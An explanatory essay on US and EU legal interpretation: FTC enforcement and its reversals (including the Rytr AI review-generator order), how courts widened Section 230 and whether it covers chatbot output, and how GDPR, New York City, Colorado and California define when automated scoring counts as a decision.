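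The two rulings are compatible. A statute is allowed to be vague because a court will interpret it before anyone is penalised, whereas a company that violates an order can face penalties straight away. Still, *LabMD* was awkward for the FTC, because dozens of its consent orders required the same sort of "reasonable" programme. From 2019, its new data security orders named specific measures, such as encryption and yearly staff training.

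The third test was whether the FTC could use Section 13(b) of the Act to recover money. The section lets the FTC ask a court for a "permanent injunction", which is an order to stop doing something. In the 1980s the FTC began to argue that this included making companies pay back what they had gained, and lower courts accepted that reading for more than 30 years. The Supreme Court first ruled on the question in April 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, and unanimously held that an injunction does not include such payments. The defendant, a payday lender, escaped an order to pay about $1.27 billion. The FTC can still recover money for consumers by other routes, but most are slower or require it to show that the company broke a specific rule.

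### Does the exemption follow the company or the activity?

Section 5 also exempts some businesses, including "common carriers subject to the Acts to regulate commerce". In 1914 these were mainly railways and telephone companies. Other regulators, later including the FCC, supervised them, so the FTC did not need to. But these companies can also do other business, and the text doesn't say whether the exemption covers it.

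AT&T had sold unlimited mobile data plans, and in 2011 it began slowing data for the heaviest users. The FTC sued in October 2014, alleging that AT&T had done this to at least 3.5 million customers without adequately telling them. At the time the FCC classified mobile data as an information service, so AT&T was not acting as a common carrier when it sold data. But it was a common carrier when it sold phone calls, and it argued that this exempted the whole company from the FTC's authority.

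In August 2016 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed. The same sentence of the Act exempts meatpackers only "insofar as" another statute covers them, and the judges reasoned that Congress would have used those words for carriers if it had wanted the same limit. On this reading the exemption depends on what a company is. The FTC's reading made it depend on what the company is doing. The difference is easiest to see for a company that sells phone service and other things as well:

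| Business | FTC power, 2016 reading | FTC power, 2018 reading | FCC common carrier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | No | No | Yes |
| Mobile data, while an information service | No | Yes | No |
| A news or email website | No | Yes | No |

Under the 2016 reading, neither consumer protection under Section 5 nor common carrier rules would apply to the last two businesses. The FCC had some narrower powers, and in 2015 it had proposed a $100 million fine against AT&T over the same throttling. But it would have had little power over a website. A large internet company might even have tried to avoid FTC oversight by starting a small phone service.

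The full Ninth Circuit set the panel's decision aside and ruled for the FTC in February 2018. It held that by 1914 lawyers understood "common carrier" to describe an activity, and that a railway could be a carrier for some purposes and not for others. Congress had added "insofar as" to the meatpacker exemption only in 1958, so those words were weak evidence of what the 1914 Congress meant. The FTC and the FCC supported this reading.

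Two months before the full court ruled, the FCC had voted to make internet access an information service again, and it was counting on the FTC to police providers. Under the panel's reading, the largest mobile companies would have escaped both agencies' main rules. The dispute took a little over three years to reach the full court, though the words at issue had been in the statute for more than a century. AT&T settled for $60 million in November 2019.

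### The FTC enforced a reading before writing it down

In 2009 the FTC issued a rule for companies that keep people's health records but fall outside HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law. The rule requires them to notify their customers and the FTC after a "breach of security". Most people would take that to mean a hack or a lost laptop. The FTC brought no cases under the rule for more than 13 years.

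In September 2021 the commissioners voted three to two for a policy statement that read the Health Breach Notification Rule much more widely. It covered most health apps, and it treated a company's own sharing of data without the user's permission as a breach. The rule's wording gave this some support, because it defined a breach as the acquisition of health information "without the authorization of the individual". The two dissenters objected that the FTC was already reviewing the rule and had asked the public for comments. The statement came five months after *AMG*, which had taken away the agency's usual way of obtaining money. Companies that violate the rule can owe civil penalties even for a first offence, which probably made it more attractive to the FTC.

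The FTC first applied the new reading to GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs. It alleged that GoodRx had sent details of its users' medicines and health conditions to Facebook, Google and others for advertising. In February 2023 GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. In April 2024, again by three votes to two, the FTC amended the rule to state that a breach includes an unauthorised disclosure.

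The FTC described the amendment as a clarification. Companies could fairly answer that a rule that needed clarifying in 2024 was not clear when GoodRx shared the data, mostly before the 2021 statement. But the FTC let the public comment on the amendment, which also binds companies that never signed a settlement.

### Regulation by enforcement

Critics call this practice "regulation by enforcement". They say it can deny companies fair notice, because a company may learn what the law requires only when the FTC accuses it of a violation. Baker and colleagues quote a judge who told the FTC that it ought to give companies "some guidance" about what it expects. Critics also question the practice's legitimacy. An agency that writes a rule must publish a draft, answer comments and defend the result in court, while a settlement binds only one company, which wanted the case to end. The terms can also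 suit the company badly. In 2012 the FTC put Myspace, a declining social network that had sold for $35 million the year before, under a 20-year order.

The standard defense of making rules case by case comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947, known as *Chenery II*). The Supreme Court held that the choice between a general rule and case-by-case decisions lies "primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". Some problems are hard to foresee, and an agency that has to write a rule first may write a bad one or act too late. According to the law review article *Regulation by Enforcement*, courts have set few limits on this choice. But one appeals court said that an agency may not "flit serendipitously from case to case", and inconsistent treatment of similar companies can be unlawful.

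The same article also points to a gap in this defence, since courts have said little about enforcement that replaces detailed rulemaking or avoids its safeguards. In *Chenery II*, the company challenged the order, so judges reviewed the agency's reasons, but most FTC privacy orders never get that review. The case therefore helps the FTC against the complaint that it should have written rules, but not against the complaint that no court checked its reading of the law. The fair-notice objection seems weaker for conduct like Wyndham's, which went against almost any security guide, than for GoodRx's, where the FTC gave a familiar phrase a less familiar meaning.

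### An order undone after a year

Rytr sells an AI writing tool that included a function for writing customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that this function gave dishonest users the means to deceive people and was unfair, because it could produce detailed reviews unrelated to what the user had entered. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to stop offering the function, and the order became final on 16 December 2024 over the dissents of two Republican commissioners. A lawyer who followed Solove and Hartzog would have told other AI companies not to sell review generators.

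One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025. In July the White House directed the FTC, in its AI Action Plan, to review past orders and seek to change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the Rytr order aside, its first action to carry out the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. By then the FTC had only two of its usual five commissioners (Wiggin and Dana, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*, 2025).

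The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives legal reasons as well as political ones. A company can be liable for supplying the means of deception if it provides misleading marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or should know that the buyer will break the law. The commissioners found that the complaint against Rytr established none of these. It did not allege that anyone had published a false review, and it accepted that the tool could help people write honest first drafts. On the unfairness claim, they found no likely substantial injury and said that the complaint ignored the tool's benefits. They quoted the warning in Ferguson's dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

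These are serious arguments, and the lack of any published fake review was a real weakness in the case. But the Commission had rejected most of them when it voted a year earlier, and the facts in the complaint had not changed. Rytr consented to the reversal, so nobody had a reason to appeal it. The FTC has now taken both positions on whether a review generator breaks the law, and no court has ruled on either.

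At the start of 2026, the FTC's stated policy was still to pursue those who use AI to break the law or who deceive consumers about what their AI products can do. Its example was DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness.

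Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes the change in FTC enforcement as a move from targeting tools that people could misuse to targeting the misuse itself. The FTC also wrote to companies reminding them of its 2024 rule against fake reviews. The agency made that rule through the slow public procedure it had avoided for decades, and the rule remained in force when the commissioners cancelled the Rytr order.

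## Why did the legal shield for online platforms grow wider?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from lawsuits over what their users post. Few judges ever examined the FTC's reading of its statute, but no agency enforces Section 230, so judges have done nearly all the interpreting. For about 25 years, most of them widened the protection.

In the official text on govinfo, the main provision is a single sentence that bars courts from treating an online service or its users as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from someone else. It appears under a heading about "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening of offensive material.

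Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling. In American defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper can be liable for a false statement even if it didn't know the statement was there, while a distributor such as a bookseller is liable only if it knew. The court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it screened its bulletin boards, so Prodigy would have been safer screening nothing.

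A narrow reading of Section 230 would have solved that problem. Online services would no longer count as publishers, but they could still be liable as distributors if somebody told them about a defamatory message and they left it up.

### A prank on an AOL bulletin board

On 25 April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, somebody posted an ad on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack. The ad listed "Ken" as the contact and gave Kenneth Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with it, but he couldn't change the number because he ran his business from home. By 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He phoned AOL repeatedly, and staff promised to remove the ad and close the account, but new ads kept appearing.

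Zeran sued AOL for removing the messages too slowly, refusing to post a retraction and failing to screen out similar messages. He didn't sue the person who posted them, and said AOL's poor records made it impossible to identify that person.

In November 1997, the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, ruled for AOL in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). It was the first federal appeals court to interpret Section 230, according to RCFP's *Court finds America Online protected from suit over content* (1997). Zeran argued for the narrow reading because Congress had written only "publisher". Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson first answered that nobody can commit defamation without publishing a statement, so a distributor is a type of publisher, to which the law applies a more lenient standard. He reasoned that a service that receives a complaint has to decide whether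 to keep, edit or withdraw the message. Those are a publisher's decisions, so holding AOL liable for making the wrong one would treat it as a publisher.

He then turned to the consequences of liability after notice:

1. A service would have to investigate every complaint quickly and judge whether the message was defamatory, which the number of postings made impossible.
2. It would risk liability for keeping a message and never for removing one, so it would tend to remove whatever people complained about.
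3. A service that looked for harmful messages would learn of more of them and so face more lawsuits. It would do better not to look, which was the problem Congress had set out to solve.
4. Anybody who disliked a message could put pressure on the service at no cost by calling it defamatory.

*Zeran v. AOL: Why the Fourth Circuit is Wrong* (1998) appeared in the *Journal of Internet Law* within four months of the ruling. Justice Clarence Thomas made the best-known case against the broad reading in 2020, which Brookings' *The Supreme Court and Social Media Platform Liability* calls a "detailed criticism". Lawyers in 1996 knew the difference between publishers and distributors, and Congress could reverse the Prodigy ruling without protecting distributors. The broad reading also shields a service that knows a message is false and harmful and does nothing, which fits poorly with the aim of rewarding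 Good Samaritans.

Defenders of the broad reading can point to a copyright law that Congress passed in 1998, under which a host keeps its protection only if it removes infringing material after a complaint. Congress has never added such a condition to Section 230, and a House committee report in 2002 said that courts, including the one in *Zeran*, had interpreted the section correctly.

The arguments about the word "publisher" are closely balanced, and the consequences seem to have mattered more. Wilkinson's prediction is convincing for most defamation complaints, because a service can't tell whether a stranger's accusation about another stranger is true. It is less convincing in Zeran's case, since AOL could have checked the ad by calling the number in it.

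### How far the other courts went

*Zeran* bound only the federal courts of one region, but other courts adopted it. In *Doe v. AOL* (2001), a mother said that AOL had ignored complaints about a subscriber who used its chat rooms to market sexual images of her young son. The Florida Supreme Court ruled for AOL, four to three. A California appeals court accepted distributor liability, but the California Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) and called *Zeran* the "leading case".

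Courts then applied the shield to claims that had little to do with defamation. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that a website was acting as a publisher when it recommended discussion groups to its users and sent them notifications. The ruling protected the website's own choices about what to show people, as long as users had written the material.

Courts also limited the shield during this period. Section 230 covers information from "another" provider, and it counts as a provider anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In 2008 the full Ninth Circuit applied this to Roommates.com, which required people looking for a flat to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched them on the answers. The court held that the site had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination and was not protected for that part.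 The site remained protected for a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked.

Congress added the other limit in 2018, after courts had protected Backpage, a classified-ads site accused of profiting from sex trafficking. Section 230 no longer blocks federal civil claims or state prosecutions for sex trafficking.

### Recommendations and product design

The Supreme Court had its best chance to interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The family of an American woman killed in the 2015 Paris attacks argued that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. The Ninth Circuit had ruled for Google while admitting that Section 230 "shelters more activity than Congress envisioned it would", according to SCOTUSblog's *Court agrees to hear nine new cases*. The justices sent the case back without interpreting the section, because the family's claim under anti-terrorism law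 looked likely to fail anyway.

Judges then drew a new argument from a free-speech case. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about how to select and order posts as the platform's own expression, which the Constitution protects. Weeks later, the Third Circuit decided *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl videos of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves, and she died attempting it. The judges reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, they are not information from "another" provider, so the statute did not protect TikTok's recommendations.

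The Ninth Circuit still follows its older precedents on Section 230. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), Rohingya refugees sought at least $150 billion, alleging that Facebook's algorithm was a defective product that had promoted posts inciting violence against them in Myanmar. The three judges ruled for Meta in April, but all three wrote or joined opinions saying that their court had read Section 230 too broadly. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote that the court had bound itself to its earlier decisions. Only a larger panel of the court or the Supreme Court can overrule those precedents, since a three-judge panel must follow them.

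Claims about product design do succeed when the harm doesn't depend on what users posted. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. Lawyers now use similar arguments against features that they say make social media addictive. Massachusetts' highest court refused to shield Instagram from such claims, although many courts disagree, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reported that Meta then asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms.

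In August 2026 the shield also became less useful in practice. The Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial, so a platform that fails to get a case dismissed early generally has to wait for the final judgment before it can appeal. The case arose from about 2,400 addiction lawsuits, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026).

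Defenders of Section 230 consider this a serious loss. Mike Masnick argued on Techdirt that the law's main benefit is getting bad lawsuits dismissed as early as possible. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warned that services without Meta's money will remove lawful posts to avoid legal costs. Their point about cost is good, but trial judges can still dismiss cases early. The ruling matters only when a judge declines to.

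### Is a chatbot's answer somebody else's information?

When a chatbot user asks a question, the company's model writes the answer. On an ordinary reading of Section 230, the company has therefore helped create the information, at least "in part". Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, agrees that it doesn't protect a chatbot's own output, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*.

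The contrary argument is that a model is a neutral tool that processes what other people wrote and what the user typed. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* defends a version of this argument, relying on a 2023 Supreme Court decision that treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as passive. The argument works better for a chatbot that quotes a web page than for one that invents a crime. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* similarly argues that the defence should fail where the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it.

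Early rulings mostly concern mixed cases, in which a platform's own tools act on content that others supplied. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one court refused to shield Meta because its generative AI had allegedly helped write the ads at issue. Meta kept its protection in another case that month because the plaintiffs complained about how its algorithm had amplified the ads. The first case later failed under securities law, so Meta had no reason to appeal the Section 230 ruling. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the shield to generative AI, at least early in a case.

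Congress hasn't settled whether the shield covers AI-generated content. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill denying AI companies immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it (Fortune, 2025). The Regional Court of Munich has already reached Hawley's result under German law. It treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as Google's own statements after they falsely linked two publishers to scams (Techdirt).

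### Europe made the exemption conditional

The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 protects a company that stores its users' information only if the company doesn't know the material is illegal or removes it promptly after finding out. The EU wrote into law roughly the condition that Zeran had asked the Fourth Circuit to read into Section 230. The Digital Services Act now contains the same exemption.

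The Court of Justice added a condition about the host's role. In *Google France* (2010), advertisers bought luxury brands' names as search keywords, and some sold imitations. The Court held that the exemption was available only if Google's role was "merely technical, automatic and passive". Google could take payment for the ads and still qualify, but it might not if it helped write them. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the Court held that a marketplace plays an active role if it helps sellers present or promote their offers. The test is somewhat flexible, since the Court held in 2021 that automated recommendations alone did not show that YouTube knew about particular illegal videos.

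The facts of *Russmedia* resemble Zeran's. In August 2018 someone posted an ad on a Romanian marketplace claiming that a woman offered sexual services. The ad included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her request, but copies had spread to other websites. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, and an appeal court then found that the company running the site was a mere host.

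The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a press release on the ruling of 2 December, explains that the marketplace was itself responsible for the personal data in its ads, so it could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its GDPR duties. Before publication, the marketplace must identify ads that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, it must refuse the ad unless the person described has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies. These checks are close to the screening that Wilkinson thought impossible in 1997, though software has since made it easier.

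Lawyers disagree about how much the Russmedia ruling changed. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) sees a departure from long-standing case law on hosting, while Radlanski's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* finds that the Court consistently combined existing principles and added no fundamentally new ones. Both are partly right, because the Court had long kept data protection separate from hosting rules, but few marketplaces can have expected to check who was placing an ad. The company Russmedia had also reserved the right to use its users' content (eucrim's *ECJ Strengthened Data Protection on Online Marketplaces*), so a host that claims no such right may distinguish its case.

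### Why the American reading was different

The wording partly explains the contrast. The European exemption has a notice condition and the American one does not, so the judges in *Zeran* would have had to add one. But the American text also allowed the narrow reading, which a California appeals court and three Florida justices accepted.

An early ruling by a respected court probably did more to widen the shield. It gave later judges a complete argument, and once a region's appeals court adopted it, that court's later panels had to follow. The Ninth Circuit's 2026 opinions are unusually direct evidence of this, because three judges applied a reading they thought was wrong. But being first isn't enough by itself. Appeals courts split over the autodialer definition within two years, even though they could read each other's opinions.

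Free speech helps explain why *Zeran* persuaded people. Like the journalism exemption in EU data protection law, Section 230 protects expression, so a judge who reads it broadly can claim to be defending a right. Europeans value free expression too, but in *Russmedia* the Court was enforcing another fundamental right, data protection, and it reads exceptions to that right narrowly. American law gave Zeran no comparable right to weigh against AOL's protection.

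The lack of a regulator may also have mattered. The FCC and the FTC tended to read statutes in ways that expanded their authority, and an agency in charge of platforms might have argued for the narrow reading. But *Russmedia* also began as a private lawsuit, so a court can narrow an exemption without a regulator.

Industry reliance helps explain why the broad reading of Section 230 lasted, but it can't explain the original ruling. In 1997 only about 40 million people used the internet, and the companies that depend most on Section 230 today didn't exist. Services later came to host billions of posts that nobody checks in advance, and at the *Gonzalez* hearing Justice Brett Kavanaugh raised warnings that a narrower reading would disrupt the economy. In a June 2026 post on Techdirt, Masnick blames European courts for the shortage of large European platforms, although Europe's divided markets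 and smaller pool of investment capital are also plausible causes. Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to protection based on reliance, since they launched their products before any court had ruled that Section 230 covered chatbots' answers.

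## When does a computer's recommendation count as the decision?

A chatbot company will struggle to argue that its model's answers are somebody else's words. A bank or employer that uses software to judge people has a better argument for exemption, because it can have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Several laws apply only when a machine makes the decision or contributes enough to a human one. Lawmakers in Europe and the US have chosen different words to define how much is enough.

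### A credit score in Germany

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Companies may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. They must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

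The word "solely" could make Article 22 easy to avoid, and Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* calls this a long-standing concern. A bank could have a clerk click "approve" on every refusal its software issues. European regulators said in their 2018 guidance that a token gesture isn't enough and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view of Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. The court found that the role of Uber's employees was hardly more than symbolic.

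The case of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was harder because one company calculated the score and another decided whether to lend. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends lenders a score. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether a score could itself be an automated decision.

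The answer came on 7 December 2023, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*. Article 22 has three conditions, and the judges found that scoring met all of them:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges thought it broad enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person, and the judges treated that as sufficient.
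3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

A score is therefore itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. This reasoning removes most of the effect of "solely". It doesn't matter that a bank employee signs the refusal letter, since no human took part in calculating the score. The dispute is then about the third condition and how closely lenders follow the score.

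The judges' main reason was that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap. OQ would be unable to demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Companies could therefore avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between two firms.

A critique on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, questioned whether a score can be a decision and pointed out that the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. The criticism is fair, because the same score could be a decision when it goes to a bank that follows it almost automatically and only information when it goes to a bank that doesn't, although SCHUFA does the same thing in both cases. Treating every score as a decision, including those that lenders ignore, would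 avoid this problem, but the wording of Article 22 doesn't support that either.

The ruling allowed credit scoring to continue if SCHUFA had one of the three grounds in Article 22. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about whether German law supplied one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on scoring again in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Together the two rulings entitle somebody in OQ's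 position to the explanation that SCHUFA had refused. The first ruling came more than five years after OQ's complaint.

### New York City narrowed its own law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates software that employers use to hire or promote people. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for race and gender bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the results and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and most people would probably say that a program ranking applicants for a recruiter substantially assists the recruiter.

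The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to turn that phrase into rules. CIO Dive reported that it published a first version in September 2022, revised it after a hearing, held another hearing and began enforcement on 5 July 2023. The final rules limit the phrase to three situations:

1. The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
2. The output is one of several criteria and weighs more than any other.
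3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including by a person.

The second situation is the one most employers will think about. An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight, and experience and an interview 30% each, needs an audit. If it lowers the score to 30% and raises the other two to 35%, it no longer needs one, even though the software is the same and may be just as biased. An employer that uses no fixed weights can say the score was only one consideration, which is hard for an outsider to disprove.

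Consumer Reports' *New Research* observes that the law essentially lets companies decide whether it covers them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may use them in ways the rules don't cover. Outsiders can't distinguish these employers from ones that are ignoring the law, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

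Even the published audits probably give too favourable a picture. Consumer Reports notes that the researchers inferred employers were more likely to withhold audits showing bias, since publishing one could invite a discrimination lawsuit. A lawyer might reasonably advise that breaking Local Law 144 was the smaller risk. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every public audit from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found 116.

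The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 audit, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors re-examined 32 companies, found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one, and made 13 recommendations.

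The auditors' 17 instances are only potential violations, but they suggest that weak enforcement, as well as the narrow rules, was responsible for the low compliance rate. If the narrow rules explained all of it, a second look at the same companies should have turned up very little. Complaints were unlikely to make up for the weak enforcement, because applicants learn about the software mainly from the employer's notice, and an employer that has decided the law doesn't apply won't send one.

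### Colorado wrote a wide test and then replaced the law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. It covered systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, decisions about jobs, housing, credit, medical care and similar matters. The Act defined "substantial factor" broadly, as any AI-generated factor that assists in making such a decision and is capable of altering the outcome. A score that could have changed the result was enough, no matter how many people reviewed it. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users also had to carry out impact assessments.

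Colorado replaced the law before anyone had to comply with it. Governor Jared Polis had signed it despite "reservations", and attempts to amend it in the 2025 session failed, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In a special session that August, legislators settled for postponing the start from February to the end of June 2026. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the new date. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

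The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to technology that "materially influences" a decision, almost the same phrase as in the EU AI Act's high-risk filter. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how somebody decides. The law excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses, and tools that individuals use solely to summarise or organise information for human review.

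This is narrower than the 2024 test, since the output must now affect the outcome and not merely be capable of affecting it. The duties shrank far more. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists impact assessments and risk-management programmes as duties under the old law but not the new one. Most of the remaining duties are to provide information. Employers and others must tell people that they use the technology and explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. The person can then ask for a correction of wrong data and for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. In most of the other laws, by contrast, a company can use a human reviewer to avoid the rules.

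The legislature also let the attorney general clarify "materially influence" by rule, which is unusually explicit about who should fill in the meaning. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), from August, offered two versions. Under both, the department presumes material influence when a tool produces a rank, score or recommendation about a person, the decision-maker sees it or the tool screens what the decision-maker sees, and the outcome is consistent with it. The versions differ in what a company must show to rebut this:

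- Under the first standard, a factor is trivial only if it had a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact". The best evidence is that the human recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output, or never saw it.
- Under the second, a factor is trivial if it was "not a substantial factor". It may be enough that somebody with the necessary knowledge and authority reviewed substantial other information and that this information supported the outcome.

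The second standard would bring back the words "substantial factor", which the legislature had just repealed, but with a much narrower meaning than they had in 2024. It would also be easier to satisfy, because a reviewer can read the score first, then the file, and agree with both.

An interim draft of 6 October kept a presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the department, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow the presumption to match the statute. He also objected that companies had only a statement, not binding on the attorney general, that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's requirements, and until 2030 must generally give companies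 60 days to fix a violation before enforcing them. Trial judges will therefore see few cases, and the attorney general's reading may go largely untested, much as the FTC's did.

### California narrowed its test before anyone had to follow it

An earlier draft of the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitate[s]" it. That would have included a score that a manager used as a key factor in a decision. Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups urged the agency not to over-regulate, according to StateScoop, and the final rules do not mention artificial intelligence.

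They also drop "substantially facilitate" and cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that "substantially replace" means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. "Substantially" normally means "mostly", but under this definition a system that does 95% of the work is outside the rules if a person does the remaining 5% properly.

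Under California's definition of human involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who clicks "approve" all day meets at most the last of these conditions. In this respect California's test is close to the European regulators' guidance on "solely", but California has no counterpart to *SCHUFA*. So a bank is outside the rules if its loan officer actually considers the file and can overrule the score, even if a low score nearly always leads to refusal.

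Businesses must comply with California's rules from 1 January 2027, the same day Colorado's law takes effect. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". California kept more substantial duties, including a right to opt out in some cases, but applied them to few systems, while Colorado applied light duties to many.

### One shortlist under each test

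Suppose 400 people apply for a job and software ranks their CVs. Maria ranks 150th and gets a rejection. In one company, the recruiter opens only the top 20 CVs. In another, the recruiter reads all 400, with the rank next to each, and gives equal weight to the rank, work experience and a written test.

| Test | Recruiter opens the top 20 | Recruiter reads all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Not covered, unless the rank decides almost every case |
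| New York City's rules | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado, 2024 Act (repealed) | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado, first draft standard | Covered | Probably covered |
| Colorado, second draft standard | Covered | Arguably not covered |
| California | Covered | Not covered, if the review is genuine |

The first company would struggle in any jurisdiction to argue that a human made the decision about Maria, because no human considered her. Its recruiter may have thought hard about the top 20 people, but that is a decision about them. Under the GDPR, the company would need her explicit consent, a law that authorises the practice, or a convincing case that the contract made it necessary.

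For the second company, the result depends on each law's wording. In New York, the rank doesn't outweigh the other two criteria, because all three count equally. By contrast, the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) give the example of an employer that weights an automated score equally with its interviewers' scores and must send the rejected candidate an explanation. Under the first standard, the presumption is hard to rebut because the recruiter saw Maria's rank before forming a view.

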